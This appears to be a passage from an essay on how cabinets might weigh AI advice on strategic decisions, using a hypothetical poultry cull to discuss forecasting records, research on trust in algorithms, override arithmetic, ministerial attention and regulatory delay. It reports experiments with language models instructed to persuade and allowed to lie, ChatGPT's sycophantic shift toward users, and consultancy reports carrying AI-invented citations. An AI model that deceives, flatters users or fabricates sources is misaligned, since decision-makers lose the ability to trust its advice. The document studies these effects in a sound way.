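Using 1.96 in the calculation limits the chance of seeing a difference where there is none to 5%, and using 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the real difference. A government that made five decisions a year on the scale of a national cull, and learned the outcome of every one, would need 58 years to make enough decisions for this test.

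Fewer results are enough if both advisers answer the same questions and mostly make the same mistakes. In the best case, where the better adviser is right whenever the other is, it takes nearly 80. Larger differences are also easier to detect, so about 30 results each would separate an adviser that is right 90% of the time from one that is right 60% of the time. Scoring probabilities rather than counting right and wrong answers also gives more information per result. But none of this brings the number down to the handful of major decisions a government makes in a term. Over ten independent decisions, an adviser that is right 70% of the time has about a 40% chance of doing at least as well as one that is right 80% of the time.

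AI advisers avoid this difficulty on short-term questions. A bot can answer 290 questions in an afternoon and have a record by the end of the season, which no professor of strategy has ever had. But suppliers replace their models every few months, so a model may be obsolete by the time its record is complete. Its successor will probably be better on average, but the cabinet would be inferring that from the supplier's history rather than from the new model's own record.

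### From months to decades

A record on questions about the next few months is good evidence of performance on similar questions, but it is much less clear whether that performance carries over to the long term. The best evidence is about human forecasters. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, described in the Hindustan Times, found that superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters predicted events 60 days ahead. So skill extends beyond the shortest-range questions, and better forecasters keep an advantage. But the effects of a treaty or a constitution last much longer than 300 days.

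Some abilities should carry over, such as finding relevant precedents and handling probabilities sensibly, but others may not. A bot can do well on monthly questions by reading the news thoroughly and assuming that most things will stay as they are, an assumption that fails over thirty years. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) describes trying one such system on a philanthropic project to end respiratory infections such as the common cold. The system's answer may be excellent, but nobody will be able to score it for years.

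Strategic advice also consists largely of conditional forecasts, such as what will happen if the government culls and what will happen if it doesn't. Only one of these can ever be tested. If the cabinet orders the cull, no later event will show whether the 3% chance of a pandemic without one was accurate. An adviser could have a superb record on what did happen but be poor at estimating what would have happened otherwise, and the cabinet needs those estimates to decide.

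AI may offer a way to test long-range forecasts without waiting for the outcomes. A developer can give a model only the information available at some past date and see how well it predicts what came next. With a model that had no information from after 1990, researchers could score thirty-year forecasts today. The main obstacle is leakage, because the model's training data may include the outcome. Spiro flagged 27% of his questions as likely cases of leakage. Training a model from scratch on old text would avoid this, but the cabinet would be using a different model, so the results would be evidence about the method rather than about the cabinet's adviser. There are also only so many independent wars and pandemics in the past to test it on.

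### A good record that changed little

From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, ran a tournament in which university teams forecast hundreds of geopolitical events. The Good Judgment Project won it with volunteers from the general public. In their 2015 book *Superforecasting*, Philip Tetlock, one of the project's leaders, and Dan Gardner report that the project beat the official control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second. US intelligence agencies also opened a classified prediction market for their own staff in 2010. In 2018 Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner compared the market's forecasts with intelligence reports on the same questions and found the market more accurate.

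The American agencies had paid for this evidence themselves, and it concerned their central task. Yet after ten years of good results, they still relied mainly on written assessments. The market closed around 2020, and neither it nor the tournament's methods became a routine part of what policymakers read. British officials, however, opened their own forecasting platform, Cosmic Bazaar, in the same year.

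Institutions can have respectable reasons for not using accurate forecasts. A minister who is given a probability of 30% still has to decide what to do, and the questions that can be scored are often narrower than the ones she is worried about. *Telling the Future* suggests that the real challenge may now be to work out how to use accurate forecasts. Other reasons are less respectable. An analyst with twenty years' experience of a region gains little from a system that shows someone without that experience predicting events there better. *The potentials and limitations of using artificial intelligence for policymaking* (2025) predicts psychological, organisational and political barriers to AI policy advice too, and describes some of them as inherent in democratic politics.

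Unlike prediction markets, AI forecasters can explain their reasoning at any length. This should make their forecasts easier to use, although a bad forecast can also come with a persuasive explanation.

### What a minister can check

The easiest check is whether the sources exist, and governments have failed to make it. In 2025 Australia's employment department published a review of its automated system for penalising welfare recipients. It had agreed to pay the consultancy Deloitte about A$440,000 for the work. Christopher Rudge of the University of Sydney noticed that the review cited works that did not exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte repaid part of the fee and issued a corrected version, which disclosed that it had used a language model to help produce the report. Later that year journalists in Newfoundland and Labrador found citations to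 non-existent papers in a health workforce plan, also by Deloitte, that had cost the Canadian province nearly C$1.6 million.

A junior official with no expertise in the subject could have found these errors in a day using a library catalogue, but in both cases outsiders found them. The Australian department said that the corrections left the report's recommendations unchanged. That may be true, but then it is unclear what the references had been supporting. Even genuine references would not have shown that the recommendations were sound, so after confirming that a source exists, somebody should read the passage and check whether it supports the claim.

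Arithmetic is nearly as easy to check. In the influenza case, an official can redo the calculation that put the threshold for a cull at a 0.8% chance of a pandemic. She can also check whether the adviser's estimates are consistent. If it gives a 3% chance of a pandemic in the next year, but in another conversation gives a 5% chance of one in the next six months, at least one figure is wrong. Passing this test is weaker evidence than failing it, because a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

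The neutral brief also includes the question of what would change the adviser's mind. The answer should identify the claim the recommendation most depends on. Suppose the adviser replies that everything depends on whether the virus has already spread between mammals on the farms. The cabinet can then have its few available experts examine that claim instead of skimming forty pages. It can also ask what the adviser expects to happen in the next few days if the analysis is right. If the adviser expects tests to find the virus in farm cats by Thursday, and they don't, that is evidence against the analysis. A single early indicator is weak evidence about a whole analysis, but it is easy to check and arrives before the deadline.

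Ministers cannot check whether the chance of a pandemic is 3% or 0.3%, and their decision depends on which is right because the threshold lies between the two. Nor can they easily see what the adviser left out. An analysis may have real sources and correct sums but omit the one fact that matters, and a layperson who has never heard of that fact cannot notice that it is missing. The chief veterinary officer might notice if she has spent years on such outbreaks. But if she then rejects the adviser's conclusion, the ministers again have two experts who disagree, and must decide how far to follow each.

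## Deciding how far to rely on the advice

The AI adviser recommends killing every commercial flock, and the chief veterinary officer thinks it is wrong. The cabinet can side with either of them or choose something in between. In decades of experiments on choices like this, psychologists have broadly found that people follow advice too little when they already hold a firm opinion, and too much when they have no opinion and no way of finding out who was right. As a matter of arithmetic, an expert who catches most of an adviser's mistakes can still do worse than somebody who always follows its advice.

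### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude, roughly the belief that an adviser is competent and means well, whereas reliance is how far a decision-maker's choice follows the advice. A minister may trust an AI adviser that recommends a cull and still reject the advice because she could not defend it on television. Her colleague may distrust the adviser but follow its advice because he has nothing else to base a decision on. So a survey in which officials say they trust AI is weak evidence of how far they would follow its advice.

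For numerical estimates, psychologists measure reliance by the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose the minister first estimates a 20% chance that the virus has already spread between mammals on the farms. The adviser estimates 60%, and she settles on 30%. Her weight of advice is (30 − 20) / (60 − 20) = 0.25, so she moved a quarter of the way towards the adviser's estimate. A weight of 0 would mean that she ignored the adviser, and a weight of 1 that she adopted its estimate.

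Whether 0.25 is too low depends on how accurate the two of them are. If neither is biased and their errors are independent, the best weight to put on the advice is

σ_m² / (σ_m² + σ_a²)

where σ_m is the typical size of the minister's errors and σ_a that of the adviser's. If they are equally accurate, she should meet the adviser halfway, at 40%. If the adviser's errors are typically half the size of hers, the best weight is 0.8 and she should move to 52%. A weight of 0.25 makes sense only if the adviser's errors are typically about 1.7 times as large as her own.

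Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, summarise extensive research in which people often move only part of the way towards advice, a habit psychologists call egocentric discounting. Their own experiment shows that whether people appear to rely more on machines or on experts can depend on how the results are averaged. In it, 69 people played a city manager, made forecasts, and revised them after seeing advice with one of three labels. When the researchers fitted a single weight to all the rounds, people relied most on the city's own AI system, at 0.65, compared with 0.55 for both a personal AI assistant and a human expert. When they averaged each person's weights instead, the human expert came first at 0.44 and the city's AI last at 0.38. The margins of error are too wide for either ranking to mean much.

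The weight of advice also can't be calculated when the adviser agrees with the first estimate. And it measures changes in estimates, which may not change decisions. If the minister would order a cull only above 50%, raising the estimate from 20% to 30% doesn't affect the decision. For yes-or-no choices, researchers usually count how often people switch to the adviser's answer.

### Avoiding algorithms and preferring them

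In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey published experiments on what they called algorithm aversion. Participants made forecasts, for example of how well business school applicants would do, and could tie their pay to a human's forecasts or a statistical model's. Those who had seen the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it beat the human.

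Four years later Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported the opposite and called it algorithm appreciation. Their participants guessed a stranger's weight from a photograph or predicted how a song would do in the charts. They relied more on the same advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from other people.

These results conflict less than their names suggest. Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm make a mistake, whereas Dietvorst's had. People seem to expect a lot of a machine at first and to forgive its errors less readily than a person's. Logg and colleagues also mostly compared an algorithm's advice with advice from strangers, and the preference for the algorithm weakened when the alternative was the participant's own judgement. Dietvorst's participants had to choose one forecaster outright, while the weight of advice allows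 a compromise. In a 2018 paper, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts even slightly.

A cabinet that starts with high hopes for its AI adviser may drop it after one conspicuous error, even if the AI is still the best adviser available, so it would be a mistake to ask whether ministers are the kind of people who trust machines. The danger of losing a good adviser this way is greater with strategic advice than with song-chart forecasts, because a government makes so few strategic decisions that one error is a large part of the record.

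### Advisers that argue

The algorithms in these experiments gave only a number. A language model can also give arguments for its answer, and this seems to make people slower to stop relying on it.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, asked students 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic. Each student then discussed five of the questions with a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, the model argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the student. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the student, on a question the student was unsure about. Some students learned the correct answer after each conversation, and others never did.

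| Model's record in the first four conversations | Students who then adopted its answer, if they had learned the correct answers | If they had not |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Right half the time | 80% | 88% |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% |

Without feedback, the model's record made no detectable difference. With feedback it made a large difference, but 61% is still remarkably high, since it means that most students followed the model just after watching it fail four times in a row. On a question with two options, an adviser that is always wrong is as useful as one that is always right, because students can do the opposite of what it advises.

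The two columns come from separate experiments, so the researchers ran a third in which they assigned feedback at random. In it, the model argued against an answer the student had got right and felt sure of. With feedback, 67% of students gave up the right answer when the model had a perfect record, and 21% did so when it had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that may be due to chance.

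Students who received no feedback rated the model that had always been right as making somewhat fewer mistakes than the others (3.0 versus 4.0 on a seven-point scale), but they relied on all the models equally. Trust also tended to start high and fall with evidence of error, which fits the explanation of algorithm aversion above.

In a fourth experiment, members of the public talked either to GPT-5 or to another person, and always learned the answers. GPT-5 persuaded them 83% of the time and the human advisers 65%. In the last conversation, GPT-5 succeeded 90% of the time if its record was perfect and 55% if it was mixed. The difference was small for human advisers, at 51% and 45%. But a good record also makes people more likely to accept bad advice. In the first experiment, a model that had been right four times in a row then persuaded 96% of a small group of students of a wrong answer.

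These models were trying to persuade and were allowed to lie. An honest adviser would concede a point when it was wrong, so the figures probably overstate how often it would mislead people. The finding about feedback should apply better to an honest adviser, because it concerns how much people could learn about an adviser's reliability from the conversations alone, which was almost nothing.

Physics questions have correct answers, but deciding on a cull also requires choosing between aims. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) is more relevant to that kind of choice. Some of the 572 people in its final sample served as advisers. The others decided how to split a possible lottery prize of £97 between themselves and a malaria charity, after talking to ChatGPT, another participant or nobody. They rated ChatGPT far more trustworthy,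 rational and convincing than the human advisers. Yet they gave an average of £25.80 after talking to ChatGPT, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 after talking to nobody, and these differences may be due to chance.

The experiment can't show whether people ignore the AI advice they admire, because the two kinds of adviser gave such similar advice. When they suggested a donation, ChatGPT suggested £36.70 and people suggested £35.90. Similar advice should lead to similar donations whether people follow it or not. ChatGPT had also moved a long way towards its users. When the researchers asked it the question directly, it gave the whole £97 to charity all 20 times. This is a form of sycophancy, which makes an adviser popular without making it influential. The comparison with no advice is also imprecise. The gap was £4.60, but within the margin of error it could be anything from a fall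 of about £10 to a rise of about £1.

### What officials do

Findings from students and paid volunteers may not apply to civil servants. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) tested whether officials show automation bias, which means accepting a machine's advice when other available information shows it is wrong. They also tested for selective adherence, which means following advice only when it fits one's prior views.

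Their participants, all in the Netherlands, judged teachers using a performance prediction that contradicted other evidence and that they believed came from either an algorithm or a human expert. In the first two experiments, with 605 and 904 people, participants were no more inclined to follow the algorithm than the expert. But in the second, they followed a prediction of poor performance more readily when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whichever source they believed it came from.

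The 1,345 civil servants in the third experiment showed no automation bias either, and no selective adherence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc surveyed them soon after a scandal in which the Dutch authorities, relying partly on an algorithm, had wrongly accused thousands of families of benefit fraud, and suggest that the scandal had put officials on their guard against discrimination. If so, the result is an encouraging sign that officials can avoid a particular bias when they are watching for it, but a poor guide to how they would treat advice on a subject that has had no scandal.

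*Just like I thought* reports an experiment in which Dutch police officers used a realistic mock system for predicting crime. The officers trusted and followed recommendations that matched their professional intuition, and explaining the recommendations made no difference to their trust. Such officers will catch some faulty advice, but good advice will seldom correct their mistakes, because they set it aside when it differs from what they already think. An AI adviser that can hold a conversation may do better than a system that displays an explanation. In the third of the student experiments, Jones and colleagues found that conversations changed 42% of answers, while simply stating the model's recommendation changed 17%, though the students had no professional judgement to defend.

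Experience can make people rely on advice too little. Logg and colleagues also tested professionals who worked on American national security and made forecasts regularly. These experts gave an algorithm's advice less weight than lay people did, and their forecasts were less accurate as a result. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) suggests one reason. It analyses more than 60,000 judgements by some 2,000 national security officials from over forty NATO allies and partners, and finds that the officials were overwhelmingly overconfident. People who overrate their own accuracy will give too little weight to advice. Two minutes of training significantly improved the officials' judgements. Cohen and Levinthal's account would suggest that learning takes far longer, but learning to be less certain is a much smaller task than learning a subject such as virology.

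Knowledge of AI itself has a less straightforward effect. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) gave 9,000 adults in nine countries a military identification task, with help from a human or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to avoid its advice. Those who knew a little were prone to automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew most. The participants came from the general public, and the researchers compared different people rather than tracking the same people as they learned. Still, a government that gives all its officials a brief introduction to AI may want to check that the training has not made them rely on it too much.

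*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares cadets at West Point, the American military academy, with a demographically matched sample of the public. The samples were 236 cadets and 702 members of the public, according to Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026). The cadets scored nearly twice as high on AI knowledge and were less than half as likely to accept a mistaken recommendation. They also checked the system's reported confidence in its output more often.

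The researchers think that training is the most important difference between the groups. They may be right, but West Point also selects its cadets, and nobody assigned the training at random. Horowitz, who also took part in this study, told Defense One that the cadets were probably not representative of today's military. A more basic problem with using automation bias as the measure is that somebody who rejects every recommendation will never accept a mistaken one. A low rate is therefore a good result only if people still accept good advice.

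### From quick tasks to a cabinet decision

In almost all of these experiments, one person spends a few minutes on a fairly unimportant question that has an answer. It is unclear how far the results apply to a cabinet, which spends days on a very important question that may have no agreed answer.

Some of the differences should protect a cabinet from automation bias. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, examine failures outside the laboratory, involving Tesla's driver-assistance system, Boeing and Airbus aircraft, and American air defence. They conclude that automation bias can lead even knowledgeable users to make obvious errors. But drivers, pilots and air defence crews may have only seconds to question a machine, whereas ministers have until Monday, with officials who can check the sources and colleagues who are keen to find flaws.

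Strategic advice resembles the condition in which students never learned the correct answers, so ministers will find it hard to adjust their reliance to how good the adviser is. Ministers also have convictions and interests of their own, and Jones and colleagues found that the surer people were of their first answer, the less often the adviser changed it. The models persuaded 84% of students on questions where most were unsure, but only 42% in conversations about answers that students had got right and felt sure of.

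Together, these findings suggest that a cabinet may rely heavily on AI advice about technical matters on which no minister has a view, and only lightly on advice about issues ministers campaigned on. Ministers will probably accept the adviser's estimate of how many mutations the virus still needs, but the agriculture minister will resist if it recommends the cull. No one has run such an experiment on a cabinet, so this is a guess about the direction of the effect, not its size. This pattern would be unfortunate, because the ministers' prior opinion about the cull may depend on how many mutations they imagine the virus needs.

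### A second opinion on the minister's telephone

Ministers may consult other AIs besides the cabinet's official AI adviser. The Swedish prime minister has said that he often asks chatbots for a second opinion, and others surely do so without mentioning it. Liu and Sinchaisri model what happens to the official advice when this happens.

The minister starts with her own estimate, m. Her officials recommend A. With probability c, she also asks the AI on her phone, which recommends B. Her final decision is a weighted average of the numbers she has. The officials must choose A before they know whether she will consult the AI, but they can predict B by asking the same AI themselves. They want her final decision to be as close as possible to a number r.

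Suppose the minister must decide how many slaughter teams to send. She would send 20, her officials think 60 is right, and the AI on her phone suggests 50. She averages her own number with the advice she gets, weighting each equally. If the officials honestly recommend 60, she will send (20 + 60) / 2 = 40 teams without the AI, or (20 + 60 + 50) / 3, about 43, with it. To get her to send 60, they would have to recommend 100 if she doesn't consult the AI and 110 if she does.

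The model's general solution, which minimises the expected squared error, is

A = r + (r − m)/a + Δ(r − B), with Δ = (1 + 1/a) × ct / ((1 − c)(1 + t)² + c)

Here a is the weight she gives her officials relative to her own first estimate, and t is the weight she gives the AI relative to the other two combined. The first term is the honest recommendation, the second offsets her own starting point, and the third offsets the AI. In the example, a = 1 and t = 0.5. If there is a 50% chance that she will consult the AI, the officials should recommend about 103 teams. She will then send about 62 teams if she doesn't consult the AI and about 58 if she does.

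The officials miss their target only because they don't know whether the minister will ask an AI. If they knew, they could hit 60 exactly. A minister can therefore help her officials, with no downside, by telling them whether she has asked an AI and what it recommended.

The model also shows why officials might be tempted to exaggerate. They think 60 teams is the right number but recommend 103. Only three of the extra teams are due to the telephone, and the other 40 are due to the minister's attachment to her own first estimate. But the model assumes that she takes each recommendation at face value. A real minister who noticed the inflation would discount the next recommendation, and her officials would have to inflate it further. The model is therefore more useful for explaining exaggeration than for justifying it. An honest AI adviser that recommends 60 will have too little influence on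 a minister who discounts its advice, but she will still be able to treat its next recommendation as its actual estimate.

In the city manager experiment, Liu and Sinchaisri tried a simple version of this strategy. When people saw advice from both the city's AI and a personal AI, they gave the city's AI a weight of 0.37, the personal AI 0.28 and their own first forecast 0.35. The researchers wrote advice beforehand to offset the personal AI's error. This advice reduced the average final error from 30.3 to 24.9, but the difference may be due to chance. It would have cancelled the error completely if people had averaged the two recommendations and ignored their own first forecast.

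Even small obstacles kept many people from seeing the personal AI's advice. In some rounds they had to type a code within a few seconds to see it. About half obtained it when the code had four characters, and a quarter when it had ten. Of the 69 participants, 20 did not obtain it in any of these rounds. People may also rely less on advice they didn't request. Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I Stay or Should I Show?*, found indirect signs that participants followed a model's prediction less when it appeared automatically than when they had requested it. If that holds for ministers, an AI adviser that comments on every agenda item may have less influence than one that comments only when asked.

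### When overriding the adviser pays

Take a yes-or-no question with a correct answer, and an adviser that is right 90% of the time. An official reviews each recommendation and, if she rejects it, gives the opposite answer. She accepts 90% of the right advice and catches 70% of the wrong advice. Her score is

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.88

A reviewer who catches 70% of an adviser's mistakes can still make the final decisions less accurate. If the adviser is right 90% of the time, 1,000 recommendations include 100 wrong ones and 900 right ones. A reviewer who corrects 70 of the wrong ones but overturns 90 of the right ones lowers accuracy from 90% to 88%.

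To find when overriding pays, let p be the adviser's accuracy, x the share of right advice that the official rejects, and y the share of wrong advice that she rejects. Her accuracy is p(1 − x) + (1 − p)y. This is greater than p when (1 − p)y is greater than px, or

y/x > p/(1 − p)

A decision-maker who screens advice does better than one who accepts all of it only if she rejects wrong advice more than p/(1 − p) times as often as right advice, where p is the share of advice that is right. If p is 0.9, the threshold is nine. If she rejects 70% of wrong advice and 10% of right advice, her ratio is seven, so she would do better to accept everything. If she rejected only 7% of right advice and still rejected 70% of wrong advice, her ratio would be ten and she would decide correctly in 90.7% of cases, compared with 90% if she accepted everything.

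The same official is a great help to a mediocre adviser and a hindrance to an excellent one.

| Adviser's accuracy | Ratio she needs | Her score |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.5 | 82% |
| 80% | 4 | 86% |
| 90% | 9 | 88% |
| 95% | 19 | 89% |
| 99% | 99 | 89.8% |

The lower rows probably overstate how well she would do, because they keep her catch rate at 70% as the adviser improves. The few mistakes that an excellent adviser still makes are likely to be hard to catch.

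Officials should still check the advice, but they need the right sort of reason to override it. An official can ask how much more often she would notice a given problem in wrong advice than in right advice. Reliance on a laboratory study that doesn't exist may well pass a threshold of nine times. A feeling that the analysis is too pessimistic almost certainly won't pass it, since right advice about influenza will often feel too pessimistic too.

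If a decision-maker disagrees with her adviser, her disagreement is a reason to be less sure of the advice, but not enough reason to reject it. Suppose the adviser is right 90% of the time, she is right 70% of the time working alone, and their errors are independent. The adviser is right and she is wrong in 0.9 × 0.3 = 27% of cases, while she is right and the adviser is wrong in 0.1 × 0.7 = 7%. When they disagree, the adviser is therefore right 27 times out of 34, or 79% of the time. To reject the advice, she needs further evidence that is about four times as likely to appear when the adviser is wrong as when it is right.

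For comparison, in the last conversations of the fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues, people rejected 37% of the AI's wrong answers and 22% of its right ones, a ratio of only 1.7. The chief veterinary officer should do much better on a question about poultry. If she too is right 90% of the time, and again errs independently, she and the adviser are equally likely to be right when they disagree. The cabinet therefore needs to estimate her accuracy as well as the adviser's, and it may have even less evidence about hers.

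### Unequal costs and disputed aims

The override rule counts every error as equally bad, which makes no sense when one error is far worse than another. Suppose the cabinet asks only whether the strain can adapt to spread between people, and will cull the flocks unless it believes the answer is no. The adviser, which is right 90% of the time, answers no. Wrongly accepting that answer could lead to a pandemic, while wrongly rejecting it would mean culling the country's poultry needlessly.

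Let R be the cost of rejecting right advice and W the cost of accepting wrong advice. Overriding then pays when

y/x > (p/(1 − p)) × (R/W)

If accepting wrong advice does fifty times as much harm as rejecting right advice, the threshold falls from nine to 9/50, or 0.18. When the threshold is below one, the cabinet would do better to reject this answer every time than to accept it every time. It should therefore order the cull, even though the adviser is probably right that the strain can't adapt. If the adviser had answered yes, rejecting right advice would be the more harmful mistake, and the cabinet would need overwhelming evidence to override the adviser.

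This correction is easy to misuse. An adviser that recommends a course of action has presumably already weighed the harms of each outcome. A minister who then overrides the recommendation because a pandemic would be terrible is counting that harm twice. It is safer to ask the adviser for probabilities and weigh the harms openly afterwards.

A harder problem is that the rule works only when there is a right answer. The adviser's 90% and the official's 88% are both shares of correct decisions, and when people disagree about aims, there may be no correct decisions to count. The agriculture minister may accept every probability in the analysis and still put the farmers first. She has not then rejected right advice in the sense used in the formula. Even if the adviser predicted every outbreak correctly, that would not show that the minister's view of the farmers' claims was mistaken.

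Most real disagreements will be partly about accuracy and partly about priorities, and the police officers' behaviour suggests that a minister may sincerely believe the advice is faulty only because it conflicts with what she already thought. The cabinet can at least ask her for her own estimate of the chance of a pandemic, and whether she would still oppose the cull if the adviser's estimate were correct. If she would drop her objection, the dispute is about accuracy, and she needs evidence strong enough to meet the override rule. If she would still object, the cabinet has to decide how much the farmers' losses should count, and the adviser's record on influenza doesn't give the adviser authority to settle that.

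## Acting in time with limited attention and slow procedures

Suppose the ministers have heard the AI adviser and the chief veterinary officer, and have decided to follow the AI's advice. They still have to find time for the cull among their other work, and then get it past lawyers, farmers, the finance ministry and perhaps parliament. Better advice does little to speed up most of this, and a lot of advice arriving at once may slow it down.

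### Attention as the scarce resource

*Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World* (Simon, 1971) points out that information uses up its recipients' attention, so an abundance of information makes attention scarce. Most of the burden therefore falls on the reader. An AI adviser could write a hundred forty-page analyses overnight for very little money, but at two minutes a page, a minister would need 133 hours to read them.

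Simon also proposed a test, quoted in Conversable Economist (2015), for any new computer system or unit in an organisation. It saves attention only if it absorbs more of the information that people used to receive than it produces. An AI adviser passes this test if it reads the farm and laboratory reports and sends ministers two pages. It fails if ministers still get the reports, plus forty pages from the adviser, even if those pages are good.

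*The Politics of Attention* (Jones and Baumgartner, 2005) applies Simon's idea to American government. Interest groups, think tanks, universities and the government's own agencies supply far more information than policymakers can use, so the hard part is choosing what to act on. Specialists can follow many issues at once, but leaders take up only a few. While leaders neglect an issue, the gap between policy and reality widens until they notice and make a large correction, sometimes too large. A warning that leads to action when the agenda is nearly empty may be ignored when it is crowded.

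Their main evidence comes from budgets. Jones and Baumgartner (2005), in *A Model of Choice for Public Policy*, reason that if governments responded in proportion to a balanced mix of signals, yearly changes in spending would form a bell curve, because the sum of many separate influences tends to follow that shape. American budget changes from 1947 to 2003 don't fit the curve, because very small and very large changes are both too common. Other researchers have found similar patterns in British and German national budgets and in the spending of Texas school districts.

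Jones and Baumgartner illustrated the reasoning with a simulation. They added up five irregular signals and measured the kurtosis of the total, which is 3 for a bell curve and higher when extreme values are more common. Kurtosis rose from 2.94 when the signals had equal weights to 5.65 when one signal had 80% of the weight, as if leaders had fixed on a single indicator.

The inattention is inferred from budgets, which record only what governments did. That inference assumes that the signals are largely independent. A war pushes many indicators the same way at once, so it could produce a sudden jump in spending even in a government that weighed everything sensibly. The pattern of long stability and sudden jumps is therefore better established than the explanation for it.

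Records of leaders' time make the explanation plausible. Jacinda Ardern's government in New Zealand published its ministers' diaries in 2019. RNZ's *Just what does Prime Minister Jacinda Ardern do all day?* (2019) found that she spent 19 hours a week at appointments averaging 29.9 minutes, or about 38 appointments a week. Media interviews took about a quarter of that time, while cabinet meetings, parliamentary question time and similar business took 3%. Newton and Watkin, in *Diaries reveal how government ministers spend their days*, analysed more than 31,000 entries from across the government. Briefings with officials took 18% of ministers' time, while cabinet and its committees took 13%, the same share as media interviews. The diaries leave out party and constituency work, and Ardern's office said she also had a lot to read outside these hours.

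Leaders elsewhere have no more time to spare. *What does the minister do?* (Pedersen, Hjelmar and Bhatti, 2018) found that Danish ministers' working lives were fragmented and their time in greater demand than that of mayors and top civil servants. A study described in Fortune (2018) recorded how 27 chief executives spent their time, in 15-minute units. They averaged 37 meetings a week, and most of their periods alone lasted an hour or less, according to Associations Now (2018). Half an hour is enough time for a leader to approve a recommendation, but not to work through the analysis behind it.

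A crisis takes up even this time. The Institute for Government (2023), a British think tank, warns new ministers that crises will stop them keeping to a strict schedule in any week. On 15 March 2019 a gunman attacked two mosques in Christchurch. Ardern's diary lists a speech about the Taranaki region and then only entries about the attacks. Ministers held 109 meetings about the attacks in March and April. They were surely right to, but a warning about poultry that arrived in the same week would probably have had to wait.

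### A queue of decisions

A simple model shows how quickly delays grow as a leadership group approaches its limit. Suppose the group can settle five major questions a week on average, one at a time and in order of arrival. Questions arrive at random, and the time each one takes is random too. If λ questions arrive each week and the group can settle μ, the standard result for such a queue is that the average time from a question's arrival to its decision, in weeks, is

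1 / (μ − λ)

This holds only if λ is less than μ. Otherwise the backlog keeps growing.

| Questions arriving per week | Average time to a decision | Average number undecided |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 week | 4 |
| 4.8 | 5 weeks | 24 |
| 40 | no stable average | grows by 35 a week |

When the number of questions rises by a fifth, from 4 a week to 4.8, the average time a question takes becomes five times as long. The group still has a little spare time, but it can't save spare time from a quiet week for a busy one. In this model, 37% of questions take more than a week when four arrive each week, and 82% do when 4.8 arrive. The influenza decision, which is due within a week, would often be late if ministers took questions in the order they arrived.

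An AI adviser could make the queue longer or shorter. One that is good at spotting problems brings ministers more questions, and this alone might raise the number arriving each week from 4 to 4.8. At that rate, if ministers can settle five questions a week, the average question takes five weeks from arrival to decision. If the adviser also helps them settle six a week, the average falls to less than one week.

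The last row of the table corresponds to Forethought's scenario of a century's technological progress in a decade. Forethought imagines the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast. The Cuban Missile Crisis would then last 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, wrote that if the group had had to decide within 24 hours, it would probably have taken a very different and much riskier course. Because human thought and conversation would not speed up with the technology, Forethought also imagines the century passing at its normal pace, but with everybody awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

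If major questions also came ten times as often, four a week would become 40. After 13 weeks the group would have a backlog of 455, which would take 91 weeks to clear even if no more arrived. Faster technology might not bring a cabinet proportionately more questions, because most inventions don't need a minister's attention. But a much smaller increase would still overwhelm this group. At five questions a week, a quarter more than the original four, its queue would have no stable average length.

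Real governments have remedies that the model leaves out. They can delegate. If ministers pass 36 of the 40 questions to officials or agencies, the other four again take a week on average, although passing on 30 would not be enough. The officials then need the absorptive capacity that the ministers would have needed. Governments can also use triage and take the most urgent questions first. The decision on the cull then moves to the front, and some questions at the back will resolve themselves. But somebody has to judge how important a question is before anyone has studied it, and in Jones and Baumgartner's account, that is how leaders come to neglect issues. Ministers can also bundle questions, for example by settling one rule for all farm outbreaks instead of deciding each case. The rule takes longer to agree, and any mistake in it will affect every outbreak.

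The model is too optimistic in other ways. It assumes that questions arrive independently, but an epidemic raises questions about schools, borders and unemployment at once. It also assumes that a cabinet with 400 questions waiting decides each one as well as a cabinet with four.

### From decision to action

Once ministers have decided, they should check that they have the legal power to act. In a case much like the invented cull, Denmark's government announced its decision before it had that power. On 4 November 2020 the prime minister, Mette Frederiksen, said that the country would kill all its farmed mink, more than 15 million animals, because a mutated form of the coronavirus had spread from mink to people. Within days the government admitted that it had no legal power to order the killing of healthy mink far from any infected farm. The agriculture minister resigned two weeks after the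 announcement. Parliament provided a legal basis on 21 December, when most of the animals were dead.

Permanent rules take much longer. Suppose the AI adviser also recommends making poultry farms filter their air to protect workers. In the United States this would probably be a matter for the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates hazards at work. OSHA's rule on silica, a dust from cut stone and concrete that scars the lungs, went through these steps:

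- **1974:** A federal research institute recommended a limit of 50 micrograms per cubic metre of air.
- **1997:** OSHA put a new silica rule on its agenda.
- **2003:** It consulted a panel of small businesses.
- **February 2011:** It sent a draft to the White House office that reviews regulations. The office normally has 90 days, but kept this draft for two and a half years.
- **September 2013:** OSHA published its proposal, then took written comments and held hearings.
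- **March 2016:** It issued the final rule, with a limit of 50 micrograms.
- **September 2017:** It began enforcing the rule in construction.
- **December 2017:** A federal appeals court rejected the industry's challenges.

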